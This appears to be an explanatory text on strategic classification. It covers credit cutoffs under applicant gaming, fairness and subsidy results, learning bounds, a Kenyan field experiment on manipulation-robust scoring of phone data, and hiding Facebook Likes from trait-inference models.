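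Another option is to raise the cutoff gradually, since people need time to learn how a rule works. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways to game Amazon's book recommendations.

The burden can also fall more heavily on one group. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Any increase in the cutoff therefore widened the difference in burden between the two groups, and it widened faster when points were harder to gain. The scores and repayments were real, but the study assumed how hard each point was to gain and did not observe anyone changing a score.

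### When adapting costs some people more

Two groups with identical scores can face different costs to raise them. Suppose ten points cost members of one group 2 instead of 1, perhaps because they have less spare money to pay off debts. They will pay for at most 25 extra points, so a cutoff of 650 shuts out qualified members whose true scores are between 600 and 624. Lowering the cutoff to 625 would admit exactly the qualified members of this group, but it would also admit members of the other group whose true scores are between 575 and 599 and who would not repay.

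*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. If the lender must use one rule for everybody, any sensible rule can wrongly accept only members of the group with lower costs and wrongly reject only members of the group with higher costs. In the example, the sensible cutoffs run from 625 to 650. If the groups are equally large and their scores are evenly spread, all these cutoffs produce the same number of mistakes. A lender for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad then has no reason to prefer one cutoff, although the choice decides which group the mistakes affect.

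Whether each extra point costs more or less than the last can break the tie between the two cutoffs. Under the same conditions, the lender does best with the cutoff that suits the higher-cost group if each extra point costs less than the last, and with the one that suits the lower-cost group if each costs more.

An obvious remedy, having the lender pay part of the higher-cost group's expenses, can fail to make any applicant in either group better off. Suppose the cutoff is 625 and the lender offers to pay half. Both groups now face the same cost per point, so the lender can raise the cutoff to 650 and make no mistakes. But a higher-cost applicant whose true score is 610 used to pay 3 for 15 points and now pays 4 for 40 points, even with the subsidy. A lower-cost applicant with the same true score used to pay 1.5 and now also pays 4.

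Hu and colleagues prove that such cases can arise when the lender chooses both the subsidy and the cutoff in its own interest. In their main example, the lender pays about 44 per cent of the higher-cost group's expenses and raises the cutoff from 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, which harms members of both groups and helps no one. A subsidy can also help applicants. If the cutoff had been 650 from the start, the same subsidy would have let in the qualified applicants between 600 and 624. Hu and colleagues suggest that a lender who wants to help should keep its decisions the same when it introduces a subsidy.

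### Applicants and spam senders in one model

All applicants want a loan, whether or not they would repay it, whereas in the spam game only the spam senders alter their messages. Suppose only applicants who would default raised their scores. With a cutoff of 600, the lender would accept the defaulters between 550 and 599. With a cutoff of 650, it would accept no defaulters but would reject every applicant between 600 and 649 who would repay. Any cutoff in between would lead to some of both mistakes. The lender in the original example could avoid both only because applicants who would repay were also willing to pay for 50 points.

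The same difference appears in how the two kinds of classifier are trained. As the section on malware showed, an attacker who can make a change of size ε can push any example by up to $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ towards the wrong side of the threshold, where $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, use the same norm in a training loss for applicants:

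$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - y\,(\text{score} + u\lVert w\rVert_*)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 for people who would repay and −1 for the rest, the score is measured from the cutoff, and $u$ is the largest change that an applicant would pay for. Unlike the attacker, applicants always push their scores upwards, which makes those who would default harder to classify correctly and those who would repay easier.

Sundaram and colleagues put both situations into one model by giving each person a number $r$ that measures how much they want to be accepted. The model becomes Hardt and colleagues' game if $r$ is the same positive number for everyone, and worst-case evasion if everyone wants the wrong decision about themselves. Setting $r$ to zero for honest senders gives a spam game in which nobody alters legitimate mail.

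The model also allows preferences that fit neither pattern. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, rules determined who could be tested. People who could work from home often wanted a test, while some who would lose income in quarantine preferred to avoid one.

The number of training examples a designer needs depends on the *VC-dimension* of the type of classifier. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way. A more flexible type has a higher VC-dimension and needs more examples. Linear classifiers with $d$ features have a VC-dimension of $d+1$. The *strategic VC-dimension* is the same measure, calculated after everyone has played their best response.

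Sundaram and colleagues prove that if a given change costs the same for everyone, the strategic VC-dimension of linear classifiers is still at most $d+1$, whatever people's preferences are. For a lender that uses 20 features, the bound is therefore 21 whether it faces ordinary applicants, attackers or a mixture, so adaptation hardly affects how much data the lender needs.

If the cost of a change depends on where a person starts, the strategic VC-dimension can, in the worst case, be infinite even with two features. No fixed number of examples is then enough to guarantee a good linear rule. Hardt and colleagues' method still works for separable costs, which can also depend on the starting point, partly because it is not limited to linear rules.

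The best rule can be hard to find even with enough data. Sundaram and colleagues show that fitting a linear classifier is NP-hard when applicants' preferences can be arbitrary, even if any given change of features is equally hard for everyone. The problem becomes tractable if everyone who should be rejected wants acceptance more than anyone who should be accepted does, as in hostile evasion.

### If the lender misjudges the costs

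The cutoff of 650 is right only if ten points cost 1. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different cost functions of a common type, however similar, there is some population for which a perfect rule exists under each, but a rule that is perfect under one may do no better than guessing under the other. Suppose every applicant who would repay has a true score of exactly 600. If ten points cost 1.02 instead of 1, these applicants will be willing to add only 49 points, and the lender will reject them all.

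Real applicants are more spread out, so a small error in the cost function usually causes few mistakes. But a lender that must choose one rule and keep it can't measure the error by watching how people respond. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose choosing a set of cost functions that probably includes the true one, then finding the rule that does best in the worst case across that set.

For example, the lender might believe that ten points cost between 0.8 and 1.25. Applicants would then pay for between 40 and 62.5 points. With a cutoff of about 651, the lender wrongly accepts people up to about 11 points below 600 if points are cheap, and wrongly rejects people up to about 11 points above 600 if points are expensive. A wider range of possible costs would mean more mistakes, so this approach works best when the lender already knows the approximate costs. A lender that can run trials could measure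 them, as researchers did with phone users in Kenya.

### Applicants who do not calculate

Few people work out an exact best response. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) instead model applicants with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. The applicants in their model feel losses more strongly than gains, judge their position against a rough reference point, and overestimate small chances of success.

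A lender that expects applicants to calculate perfectly can then make two kinds of mistake. The first is *over-defence*, or guarding against changes that people do not make. If applicants felt costs 2.25 times as strongly as gains, the default value in Lv and colleagues' experiments, but were otherwise rational, they would pay for only 22 points. A cutoff of 650 would then reject qualified people whose true scores are between 600 and 627. The second is *under-defence*, in which people change more than the lender expected. Someone whose true score is 590 might spend 6 to get a loan worth 5, and the lender would wrongly accept them.

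Lv and colleagues compared classifiers on six datasets with simulated applicants. Classifiers designed for rational applicants lost 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy when applicants behaved irrationally. On credit data, for instance, accuracy fell from 76.1 to 69.5 per cent, while a classifier designed around the psychological model reached 82.4 per cent. When applicants were rational, the new classifier's accuracy ranged from about 3 points lower to 1 point higher than the standard one's.

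As in the 2004 spam experiment, the simulated people behaved much as the designers of the new classifier had assumed. The results show that wrong assumptions about behaviour can make a classifier much less effective, but they are weak evidence that real loan applicants have these particular biases. A lender could estimate the biases if it had records of how people changed their features.

*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people respond separately. Its applicants copy similar people who have succeeded. An applicant can do this without knowing the rule, and may end up well above the cutoff if the person they copy is well above it.

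### Gaming or improvement

The basic model treats every change as gaming, but some changes make people more likely to repay. Paying off a debt may raise a borrower's score and also leave more money to repay the next loan, while opening an extra account may only raise the score. Hu and colleagues count test preparation as gaming. They assume that courses raise scores without preparing students any better for college, although the courses cover some of the exam's content.

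Miller and colleagues (2020) and several later groups separate gaming from improvement by asking which features cause the outcome and which merely accompany it. A school would encourage learning by rewarding study time, but not by rewarding books in the attic. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this approach requires knowing the causes in advance, and that this knowledge is often unavailable.

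Shrivastava and colleagues instead assume that people who change their features become like those who had the new features all along. A borrower who moves from 570 to 620 is then as likely to repay as someone who was always at 620. They prove that, under this assumption and with a single score, the best cutoff lies between the one for people who never adapt and the one for people who only game the rule.

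A lender can benefit from a cutoff above the ordinary one even when applicants really improve. At the ordinary cutoff, an applicant is as likely to repay as not. Everyone who adapts stops exactly at the cutoff, so the lender would accept many people with only even odds of repaying. Raising the cutoff improves the odds for everyone who still finds it worthwhile to reach it. Shrivastava and colleagues also find that, if the lender cannot estimate how much people improve, the cutoff designed for gaming is a better substitute than the ordinary one.

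The model's central assumption fails when people game a rule. For example, keeping unread books in the attic does not make a child like the children of keen readers. The model is most plausible for features such as qualifications and work experience, which are hard to acquire without gaining some of the related ability.

Some groups can improve more easily than others, and this remains a problem even when the improvement is real. Hu and colleagues warn that the result may be worse in the long run, because the group that can improve more easily will appear to have earned its advantage.

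### Learning a rule while people adapt to it

Most of these methods need data from before anyone adapted. A new lender may instead have to learn its rule from applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to the current rule. The *perceptron* is a simple method for learning a linear rule this way. It shifts the rule's weights towards a person's features after wrongly rejecting them, and away from those features after wrongly accepting them.

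When applicants adapt, the ordinary perceptron can cycle through the same rules and make mistakes forever, even if a perfect rule exists. This happens because the lender sees only the altered features, and applicants alter them differently each time the rule changes. In 2021, Ahmadi and colleagues introduced a *strategic perceptron*, which sets a higher bar for acceptance, much as the lender did by moving its cutoff to 650. It makes a limited number of mistakes if some linear rule separates the two groups perfectly, but this guarantee can fail with even a few exceptions.

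*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) gives a method that handles a small share of exceptions and reduces the number of applicants whose true class the lender has to find out. The lender investigates only rejected applicants who are close to the boundary. Their features are genuine, because applicants have no reason to make a change that won't get them accepted. Reducing the excess error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent roughly doubles the number of investigations.

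The proof assumes that the lender knows the costs and that true features are spread evenly in all directions around a central point. Every wrongly accepted applicant then has a mirror image among the wrongly rejected, so the lender learns as much from the rejected alone. In practice, rejected applicants are also hard to learn from, because a lender normally finds out whether people repay only by giving them loans. It would need experts to judge the applicants it had turned down.

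Testing a new rule on old applications can also be misleading. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) gives an example with two linear rules. The first is wrong 20 per cent of the time once people have adapted to it, and the second 25 per cent. But if the owner tests the second rule on features that people submitted under the first, it seems to be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. An owner who switched would make more mistakes, because people would then adapt to the second rule.

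Chen and colleagues measure a learner by its *Stackelberg regret*, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best fixed rule would have made, given how people would have responded to that rule. The usual measure, *external regret*, makes the comparison using the features people actually submitted. They prove that in some cases a learner that does well on one measure must do badly on the other.

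Their algorithm, GRINDER, assumes that nobody can change their features by more than a distance δ. Someone's true features then lie within δ of what they submitted, and anything they might have submitted under another rule lies within 2δ of it. Any rule whose boundary is more than 2δ from the submitted features would have made the same decision whatever the person did. The owner can therefore use one application to evaluate many other rules.

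Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study rules of any kind, including linear ones, when the lender knows which changes people can make. They show that the lowest achievable Stackelberg regret grows no faster than regret in ordinary online learning, where nobody adapts. For a lender choosing among 1,000 rules over 10,000 applicants, their upper bound is about 260 extra mistakes, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 2,000 for an earlier method.

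The lender has to choose its rule partly at random, but it reveals the choice before each applicant responds. If applicants know only the probabilities, the lender's regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. By contrast, a random spam filter protects its owner only while the sender doesn't know which filter will check the message.

Hutton and colleagues describe a simple method for cases where one of the candidate rules is perfect. The lender usually picks a rule at random from those it has not yet discarded, but occasionally announces that it will accept the next applicant whatever their features. That applicant has no reason to change anything, so the lender sees their true features and can discard every rule that would have misclassified them. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 applicants, the lender would accept about 260 people this way, including any who would default.

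## A field experiment with phone users in Kenya

A lender that publishes its scoring rule can allow for gaming only if it knows how hard applicants find it to change each feature. Theorists of strategic classification usually take this difficulty as given, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured it in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They paid people in Nairobi to change their phone use, built scoring rules from the resulting estimates, and tested the rules on participants who were trying to game them. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had done this.

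The paper first circulated in November 2018, and its main text dates from 24 October 2025. An online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), also titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, followed on 5 August 2026. The American Economic Association hosts the appendix, which suggests one of its journals has accepted the paper.

Lenders in Kenya already use apps to record people's calls, texts and movements, and models to turn those records into credit scores. By one estimate from 2018, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Some borrowers have learned to manipulate their scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out one lender's scoring rule, then taken $30,000 in a day.

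### How far a reward moves behaviour

In the model, the owner of the rule pays each person an amount that depends on their behaviour:

$$\pi(x) = \alpha + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_nx_n.$$

Here $x_k$ is a behaviour such as the number of calls made in a week, $\beta_k$ is its weight, and $\alpha$ is a fixed amount. There is no cutoff, so a person gains a little from each change in the right direction, whatever their score.

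Each person has a natural level of each behaviour, $x^0_k$. Changing it to $x_k$ has a cost of $\tfrac12 c_k(x_k-x^0_k)^2$, so each further unit of change is harder than the last.

Suppose a single feature has a weight of 2 and a cost of 4. Once a person has changed it by $d$, changing it further costs $4d$ per unit and earns 2 per unit, so the person stops at $d = 0.5$. The decision rises by 2 × 0.5, or 1. The change costs the person ½ × 4 × 0.5², or 0.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.5.

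With several features, the best response is

$$x^* = x^0 + C^{-1}\beta,$$

where $C$ is a matrix of costs. The numbers on its diagonal are the costs of the separate behaviours, and the others allow for one change making another easier or harder. If those others are all zero, each behaviour simply shifts by $\beta_k/c_k$.

Doubling a weight quadruples the shift's effect on the decision, because the person shifts the behavior twice as far and each unit counts twice as much. In the example, the shift would raise the decision by 4 if the weight were 4.

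If the weight is 2 and everyone's cost is 4, the owner can cancel the effect of gaming by subtracting 1 from $\alpha$, much as the lender in the previous section raised its cutoff. But suppose half have a cost of 2 and the other half a cost of 8. The decisions about them rise by 2 and 0.5, respectively. Subtracting the average rise, 1.25, leaves the first group 0.75 too high and the second 0.75 too low, and the owner cannot tell who is in which group. Björkegren and colleagues call this *manipulation noise*.

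A smaller weight reduces the noise but makes less use of the feature. Suppose the right decision rises by 2 for each unit of natural behaviour, which has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to cost. The best weight is then about 1.67. The mean squared error from noise and from underusing the feature totals 0.38 at that weight, compared with 0.56 at a weight of 2.

### Why ordinary shrinkage does not solve the problem

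The *strategy-robust* rule finds this compromise for all the features at once. If $y$ is the decision that the owner would make with full knowledge of a person, the rule solves

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\alpha-\beta'(x^0+C^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big].$$

Ordinary regression minimises the same expression without the term $C^{-1}\beta$, so it assumes people will behave as they did before the rule existed. The robust rule is somewhat less accurate on that earlier behaviour but more accurate once people respond to the rule. The owner needs to know how costs vary across the population, but not any one person's costs.

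LASSO, the standard method in the experiment, also shrinks weights, some of them to zero, by adding the penalty $\lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|$ to ordinary regression. This penalty suits an attacker who can shift every feature equally far. It does not account for the fact that phone users find some behaviours much easier to change than others.

Björkegren and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulation of two behaviours. The first predicted the outcome better, with a slope of 1.4 against 1, but took only an eighth as much effort to change. As the penalty increased, LASSO dropped the second behaviour, which people could hardly game. The robust rule moved weight towards the second behaviour as gaming became easier.

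The robust rule may increase the weight on a behaviour even when it is easy to change. This can happen when the people who game most easily are also the ones the owner wants to reward, because gaming itself then helps identify them.

### Random rewards

Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app called Smart Sensing and install it on the phones of 1,557 adults. The app recorded more than 1,000 features, including calls, texts, battery levels and the use of other apps. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash rewards through weekly challenges.

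In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment and did not have to do anything, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, each participant faced a simple challenge that rewarded one behaviour. One challenge paid 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Another began with 100 shillings and deducted 3 for each call received during working hours. The app assigned both the behaviour and the size of the reward at random, so participants offered different rewards did not differ systematically in other ways.

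The cost of a behaviour is calculated from how much people change it in response to a reward. If a reward of 2 cents per call leads people to make four extra calls, the cost is 2/4, or 0.5. The estimates below are for someone with average gaming ability and no advanced technical skills.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra actions per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
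| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Making a call that goes unanswered | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were cheap, and people could easily change how many they sent, while calls cost more. People could make extra calls more easily than they could get others to call them. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

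One of the highest estimates is the cost of changing average call length by one second, at about 3.1 million, which means only that the method found almost no response to the reward. The estimation also pulled responses towards zero, which raised the high cost estimates further. Some of the low estimates are uncertain too. A direct comparison of rewarded and unrewarded weeks estimated the response for texts sent at 24.5 for a one-cent reward, with a standard error of 16.

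People who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9 per cent easier to change their behaviour. Differences that the survey did not explain were much larger. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found changes twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

Two checks supported the model's form. Behaviour rose roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, although people responded less to deductions. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more between people, which fits the assumption that a person with high gaming ability finds every change easier by the same factor. The experiment could not measure well how rewarding one behaviour affected others, so the final model set those effects to zero, although some probably existed. For example, rewarding missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts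 to ring.

### Paying people to look rich

The final phase ran from November 2019 to January 2020. Participants could now earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having one of eight characteristics, such as high income or intelligence (an above-median score on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns). For each challenge, the app randomly assigned either the LASSO rule or the robust rule, and either hid or disclosed it. Participants who saw the rule got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour.

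Each rule used at most three features, so that people could read it on a small screen. The LASSO rule for income paid 0.63 shillings for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 shillings for each call made and deducted only 0.11 for each text sent. It had no separate payment for texts received, but deducted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening.

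Based on the estimated costs of changing behavior, someone with average gaming ability would respond to the LASSO rule by sending about 11 fewer texts and making 1.3 more calls a week. That person would earn about 5 cents more under the LASSO rule and about 1 cent more under the robust rule. These sums hardly matter to an owner who pays out more than $3 a person, and the owner can offset them by adjusting the fixed amount. Under the model, the harm from gaming should come from differences between people.

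Participants who did not see the rule tended to guess wrongly. Across all outcomes, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent when the rule was disclosed. Most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

### What disclosure cost

Björkegren and colleagues scored each rule by comparing its payments with the correct ones. The correct payment for intelligence was 1,000 shillings for people above the median and nothing for the rest. The correct payment for income rose with earnings, up to the same limit. The table gives the root mean squared error in dollars, averaged over all the outcomes. This measures the typical size of an error, with more weight on large errors.

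| Situation | LASSO rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for gaming | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule disclosed, as the model predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Rule hidden, actual result | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed, actual result | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the LASSO rule's error by 23 per cent, from $3.78 to $4.64 (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Disclosing the robust rule instead would give an error of $4.13, which is 9.3 per cent above $3.78 (standard error 4.2 points). Switching to the robust rule therefore removed 59 per cent of the increase in error caused by disclosure.

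The 9.3 per cent figure is meant to show what an owner would lose by giving up secrecy, so it compares the disclosed robust rule with the hidden LASSO rule. The robust rule's own error was about 11 per cent higher when disclosed than when hidden.

The 59 per cent figure is rough, with a standard error of 18.7 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth of the cost to nearly all of it. The direct comparison between the two disclosed rules is firmer, with a difference of $0.51 (p = 0.021). This result held when Björkegren and colleagues left out participants who had earlier faced a simple challenge about one of the behaviours in the rule. For income alone, the difference was $0.19 and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.495), since fewer than 100 participants saw each version of the rule.

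The estimated losses from disclosure also changed between drafts, although the experiment stayed the same. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported losses of 23 per cent for the standard rule and about 8 per cent for the robust one. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17 and 6 per cent.

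### How precisely an owner must know the costs

The model predicted the robust rule's error well, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13, but greatly overestimated the LASSO rule's error. Björkegren and colleagues concluded that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that an owner may not need precise cost estimates to do that.

A survey of 13 experts and 158 online workers gave this idea some support. They guessed how Kenyans would respond to rewards for various behaviours, and their guesses were used in place of an experiment. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, in simulations of the disclosed income rule, a robust rule built on the guesses had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for LASSO and $3.59 for a rule built on the measured costs. For predicting intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

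### Small rewards, short weeks and weak predictions

Participants who saw the rule earned between $3 and $4 on average, close to the typical digital loan of $4.80 in Kenya at the time. The stakes were therefore realistic for small loans, except that participants could keep the money instead of having to repay it. People may also work harder to game a rule that decides whether they get a larger loan or a job. The payments rose smoothly with behaviour, whereas a lender with a cutoff gives the strongest incentive to applicants just below it.

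Each challenge lasted less than a week, so participants had little time to experiment or to learn from one another. The fraudster in the Bloomberg report studied the lender for months. With more time, people could game disclosed rules more effectively. Secrecy could also become less valuable, since people can work out a hidden rule by testing it. The experiment compared disclosure with rules that had to stay secret for only a few days.

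Even without gaming, the rules predicted little, because phone behaviour explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence. For intelligence, paying everyone 500 shillings would have given an error of about $5.00, while the final LASSO rule was expected to give $4.97 without gaming. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to the small, fairly uniform sample and the short period of observation. When predictions are this weak, a rule can do better under gaming just by having smaller weights, which bring it closer to a flat payment. The experiment did not test a LASSO rule with a heavier penalty, so it is unclear how much of the robust rule's advantage shrinkage alone would have provided.

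The choice of outcomes probably also favoured the robust rule. Björkegren and colleagues preferred outcomes for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, a criterion not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this tends to pick cases more sensitive to gaming. They also lost one week of data to a server failure, and the robust rules relied on preliminary cost estimates that later proved not to be the best fit. The typical rule still achieved 90 per cent of the improvement that the final estimates would have predicted, so these errors are unlikely to explain the result.

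The field experiment compared the robust rule only with LASSO. In simulations based on the Kenyan costs, the robust rule also did better than rules that left out the most easily changed features, which were harder to game but lost useful information. Repeatedly retraining LASSO on gamed data brought it close to the robust rule after about four rounds, but its performance then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than it would have without retraining. The 2023 draft extended the method to decision trees, but the rules that participants faced in Kenya were all linear.

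## Hiding Facebook Likes from a model that predicts personal traits

The participants in Kenya changed their behaviour so that an app would classify them as rich or intelligent. Other people want to stop a model from classifying them at all, for instance by religion or sexual orientation. *Trait inference* is the use of models to predict such characteristics from data about people's behaviour, and it can work even if they have never disclosed them.

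*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed how much a simple model could infer from Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of bands, brands, films and other pages. Likes were public by default at the time. The data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app whose users had taken psychological tests and agreed to let researchers record their profiles. The study covered 58,466 volunteers in the United States, who averaged 170 Likes each.

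Kosinski and colleagues put the Likes in a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 pages. They then reduced the columns to 100 or fewer with *singular value decomposition* (SVD), a method that finds groups of Likes that tend to occur together. They used logistic regression on the reduced columns to predict yes/no traits and linear regression to predict numerical ones, such as age.

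Given one gay man and one straight man chosen at random, the model gave the gay man the higher score 88 per cent of the time. It ranked 95 per cent of pairs correctly for African American and white users, 85 per cent for Democrats and Republicans, and 82 per cent for Christians and Muslims. It ranked only 60 per cent correctly for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

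The University of Cambridge announced that the models were 88 per cent accurate "for determining male sexuality". This figure is how often a model would correctly pick out the gay man from a pair of one gay and one straight man, not the percentage of all men it would classify correctly. Because gay men are a small minority of users, a model with this score can still be wrong about most of the men it identifies as gay.

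Few of the useful Likes had an obvious link to the trait they predicted. Fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages that were each only weak evidence, such as "Britney Spears". One of the best predictors of high intelligence was "Curly Fries". People who avoid Liking pages explicitly linked to a trait may therefore still reveal it, and they can't easily guess which Likes matter. Kosinski and colleagues hoped that companies would give users "transparency and control over their information".

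In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015) proposed a "cloaking device" that would let a user withhold chosen Likes from a model. They also asked how many Likes a user would have to withhold before the model no longer drew a particular inference.

### Cloaking as evasion with deletions only

*Cloaking* a Like tells the platform to treat the user as if they had never clicked it. To choose which Likes to cloak, a user needs an *evidence counterfactual*, Chen and colleagues' term for a minimal set of evidence without which the model would not have drawn the inference. Martens and Provost introduced the idea in 2014 to explain why a model put a document in a particular class.

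Finding the smallest such set is the spam sender's problem with fewer options:

| | Spam sender who knows the weights | Facebook user who cloaks Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Features | words in a message | Likes on a profile |
| Possible changes | add, remove or replace words | hide existing Likes |
| Cost of a change | may differ between words | 1 for every Like |
| Model | linear, known and fixed | linear, known and fixed |
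| Decision to reverse | the filter blocks the message | the model gives the user a score above the cutoff |
| Lowest cost of reversing it | minimal evasion cost | cloaking effort |
| Purpose | to deliver an advertisement | to protect privacy or correct a mistake |
| Who makes the change | the sender | the platform, at the user's request |
| Who else sees it | the recipient | nobody, as friends still see the Like |

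These users can only remove features, unlike the PDF attackers in an earlier section, who could only add them. If the four words in the first section's message were four Likes, the user would have to hide the two with the largest weights, so the *cloaking effort* would be 2.

In general, let $s$ be the user's score and $c$ the cutoff, and let $b_1, b_2, \dots$ be the weights of the user's own Likes in descending order. The cloaking effort is the smallest number $k$ for which

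$$s - (b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_k) \le c.$$

Hiding the Likes with the largest weights first is optimal because no other set of $k$ Likes can lower the score more, so if those $k$ don't bring it down to the cutoff, no other $k$ will. Every Like takes the same effort to hide, so there is no knapsack problem like the one spam senders faced when their changes took unequal effort.

A user who hid Likes without knowing the weights could do much worse, because some Likes have negative weights and hiding one of those raises the score. If the user in the example had also Liked a page with a weight of −2, hiding that Like would strengthen the unwanted inference.

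The model of Kosinski and colleagues assigns weights to 100 groups of Likes, not to individual Likes. Each group is a weighted sum of Likes, so the calculation is linear and can be rewritten with one weight per Like. If a group has a weight of 2 and a Like contributes 0.3 to that group, the Like gets a weight of 0.6 from it, plus whatever it gets from the other 99 groups. The rewritten model gives every user the same score as the original.

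Cloaking differs from a spam sender's evasion mainly because it requires the other side's help: the user needs Facebook to identify which Likes matter to the prediction and then ignore them. A company that had already copied the user's public Likes could keep using them in its own model. But a user who hides a Like for a band from the model can still share it with friends, whereas a spam sender who deletes a word from a message also deletes it for the reader.

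In 2014, Facebook offered a related feature, "Why am I seeing this ad?", which partly explained why an advertiser had reached a particular person. Users could also block advertisers and stop Facebook from using some categories of information to target them. Chen and colleagues saw this as support for their approach, but noted that the feature did not let people control inferences about their personal characteristics.

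### What falling out of the top 10 per cent means

Advertisers with a limited budget often target the people a model scores highest. Chen and colleagues therefore counted a trait as inferred if a user's score for it was in the top 10 per cent. They set the cutoff at the score of the highest-ranked user outside this group. They reported that the results were broadly similar at other cutoffs.

A user who cloaks just enough Likes to leave the top 10 per cent may still score higher than almost 90 per cent of users. An advertiser who targeted the top 20 per cent would still reach them. The cloaking effort therefore measures how much a user must hide to avoid one decision, and should not be read as the amount needed to make a trait undetectable.

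The cutoff for targeting is also the top 10 per cent however common the trait is. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, 4.6 per cent of the men were gay, so even a perfect ranking would have wrongly labelled more than half of the targeted men. The averages they report imply that only about 32 per cent of the targeted men were gay. Very high neuroticism applied to 0.4 per cent of users, so at least 95 per cent of the users targeted for it must have been wrongly labelled. Most Democrats were not targeted even without hiding any Likes, because they made up 60 per cent of the users whose party was known and only 10 per cent could be targeted.

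### How many Likes users would have to hide

Chen and colleagues used a larger set of myPersonality data, covering 164,883 people in the United States. They built models for 23 traits, some of which overlap. One model predicted whether a man was gay, another whether a woman was lesbian, and a third combined the two. Not everyone had supplied every trait, so the number of users per trait ranged from 2,490 for drug use to 164,285 for gender. The researchers used the recorded profiles to calculate the effect of hiding Likes, without anyone actually hiding them.

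The table shows the average cloaking effort for some of the traits. Its last row gives each of the 23 traits equal weight.

| Inference | All targeted users | Inference true | Inference false | Share of profile hidden (all targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbian | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.9% |
| Gay man | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 3.8% |
| IQ of 130 or more | 6.6 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 2.8% |
| IQ below 90 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 4.6 | 4.5% |
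| Democrat | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.7% |
| Aged 37 or over | 10.3 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 7.7% |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 9.6% |
| Single | 13.7 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 3.4% |
| Average of 23 traits | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 3.1% |

On average, a targeted user had to hide 7.5 Likes, or about 3 per cent of their profile. The median share across the traits was 2.3 per cent. Users had to hide the most Likes, 13.7, to block the inference that they were single, and the largest share of their profile to block the inference that they were Muslim.

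People vary widely around these averages. Chen and colleagues plotted the results for two men whom the model classified as likely to be gay. Hiding fewer than ten Likes sharply reduced the estimated probability for one of them and hardly changed it for the other.

To find out how much the links between Likes mattered, the researchers ran a comparison in which they gave each user the same number of Likes as before but drew them at random, with popular pages more likely to come up. This approximately preserved each page's popularity while removing any connection between one Like and another or between Likes and traits. They repeated this 1,000 times.

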